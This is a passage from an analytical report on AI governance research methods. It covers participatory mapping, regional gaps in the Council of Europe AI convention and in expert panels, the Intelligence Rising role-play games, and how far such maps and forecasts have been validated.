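The method comes from safety engineering. It records who can control each part of a system and what information they get back. An accident becomes more likely if someone has control but doesn't learn what effects their actions have. The participants' knowledge helped the researchers identify hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including benefits being wrongly refused and residents being unable to contest a mistake.

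The same approach would add to the map of the suspended model by showing that the ministry's order reaches the hospital through the developer, but there is no established channel for reporting the damage back to the ministry. A list of actors can include both the ministry and the hospital without showing that gap.

The Dutch study covers one system in one city, and no benefit claimants took part as claimants. Ombudsmen and civil society groups are worth including because they see many residents' cases and can explain them to officials. But they mostly meet people who complained, and someone who gave up after a refusal might have described a different problem.

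### Who is missing

The negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention gives the clearest evidence of which countries are left out. The convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the only binding international treaty on AI. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven states outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American, and none came from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia.

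Cameroon and Ghana joined the committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final, so they could follow its later work but not influence the treaty's wording. The figures do not show whether other African and Asian governments wanted to take part, lacked the staff, or saw little point in a treaty organised by a European body. The convention deals with AI in general and does not decide who gets chips or models. By contrast, 163 countries sent delegations to the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026, but that dialogue cannot bind anyone.

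Expert panels also represent regions unevenly. The 272 experts in the Delphi survey came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America, which have about a sixth of the world's people. Many of the experts volunteered for the survey, so they may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues.

Of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore. The other eight were entirely online. None of the recorded locations was in China, although every game had to represent a Chinese side. Most groups heard of the game by word of mouth, and nearly all included people who worked on AI or were training to do so.

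Studies that start in China have the opposite imbalance. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how well 24 countries are currently prepared for the risks of frontier AI, using 22 indicators and public information up to the end of August. It is not a scenario study, but it names the people involved. One of its two leaders works in Beijing and the other at the University of Cambridge. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution, the pan-African body Smart Africa, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and a Brazilian university.

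The writing group, however, came entirely from the conference and from universities and institutes in China, and the contributor list includes no American frontier developer. The report found that most of the 24 countries had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker on technical testing, verification and accountability. Outside commenters may have improved these judgements, but the contributor list doesn't show what they said or whether the writers accepted it.

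Some comparisons of countries also leave out whole regions. Prabhakar and colleagues compare eight jurisdictions, none of them in Africa or Latin America. They chose places that differ in technical capacity and style of regulation, and they do not claim that these represent the world. But a government in Nairobi or Lima that used the comparison to choose a policy would find no example from its own region.

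### Does a place on the map represent a country's people?

Researchers who compare many countries can argue that including a country on a map is better than leaving it off. Even an empty row for South Africa shows its legislators what they lack and gives campaigners a fact to quote. Diplomats can also use the map to find countries with similar rules.

Legal maps can describe a country, but representing its people also requires knowing what they want, which these maps do not record. Kenya has provisions in all four areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, but none is in binding law, and some of the strictest come from a bill that had not passed. These provisions show what Kenya's officials and legislators have proposed, but not whether Kenyans would accept a slower release in exchange for safer models.

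Standing in for someone else in a role-playing exercise is hard. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other. A British student playing the Chinese leadership has a much harder task. The facilitators still thought that China was generally more consistent and rational than the United States in reducing risk. That may be true of the Chinese government, but it may equally reflect how players in Oxford or London imagine it.

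Participants come closer to being represented when they help draw the map or can correct it. The Dutch city's staff and ombudsmen contributed their own knowledge, and Mushkani lets outsiders dispute an inventory entry, comment on it or ask for sensitive details to be removed. A community can say on the record that a project is wrongly described as "community-led", but only if it knows the inventory exists and, usually, can read English.

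Researchers could test the claim by asking hospital managers, regulators and developers in several countries to fill in their own rows of the suspended-model map without seeing the researchers' version. If the two versions usually agreed, the researchers could reasonably say that they understood these actors' positions. If the hospitals kept listing losses that the researchers had missed, including hospitals in the map would have made it seem complete when it was not.

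Even perfect agreement would not give the researchers authority to speak for anyone. A hospital manager who fills in a row has provided information but has not agreed to a suspension or chosen a delegate. To do either, the people on the map would need to take part in the decision.

### How far researchers have tested the results

Most checks so far test whether researchers recorded or rated things consistently, and few show that a map or scenario predicts what governments and companies will do.

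| Method | Reported check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Legal map of middle powers | Outside experts reviewed the findings for all 20 jurisdictions | Whether officials enforce the provisions |
| Matrix of mechanisms and scenarios | A second rater gave the same readiness rating for five of seven mechanisms | Whether others would agree with the 80 scenario ratings |
| Delphi survey | 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds | Whether the forecasts come true by 2030 |
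| Inventory of participatory projects | 98 of 131 records received the top grade for evidence | How many projects the searches missed |
| Participatory mapping | Participants compared the register with their own knowledge | Whether the method works in other cities or for frontier models |
| Intelligence Rising | Facilitators filled in a standard record for 17 of the 43 games | Whether real leaders would act like the players |

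The legal map has the firmest basis because anyone can check its entries against the text of the law. Schwab and colleagues also repeated their main analysis without twelve instruments that covered only a subclass of AI, such as generative AI, and the overall pattern remained. But they interviewed experts for only three countries and relied on written checks for the other seventeen. They used AI-assisted translation for instruments in Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean.

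Agreement between people is weaker evidence. Two raters may agree because they share an assumption, and Ansari cautions against reading much into a check of seven mechanisms. Experts in a Delphi survey can also converge because they have seen each other's answers. Saeri and colleagues found their estimates within about a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, which supports the rough scale but doesn't settle whether a risk is 2 per cent or 20.

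*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) cites a good forecasting record for role-playing in fields such as business and politics. That record may not carry over to Intelligence Rising, whose main purpose is teaching. Its three facilitators also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, and wrote the analysis. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions.

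In the games, American companies usually sided with the American government. In June 2026, OpenAI did what officials asked, but the Commerce Department took action against Anthropic and cut off allied countries at the same time. One episode can't refute a pattern from 43 games, particularly as the players were imagining a race to much more powerful AI. But it suggests that a map should allow for conflict between a government and its own developers, and between allies.

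In a fairer test, people who use different methods would each write down, before the next restriction, who will lose access, who will complain and to whom, and who will get the model back first. Others could then compare the predictions with what happened. The events of June can't test maps drawn afterward, because the mapmakers already knew what had happened.
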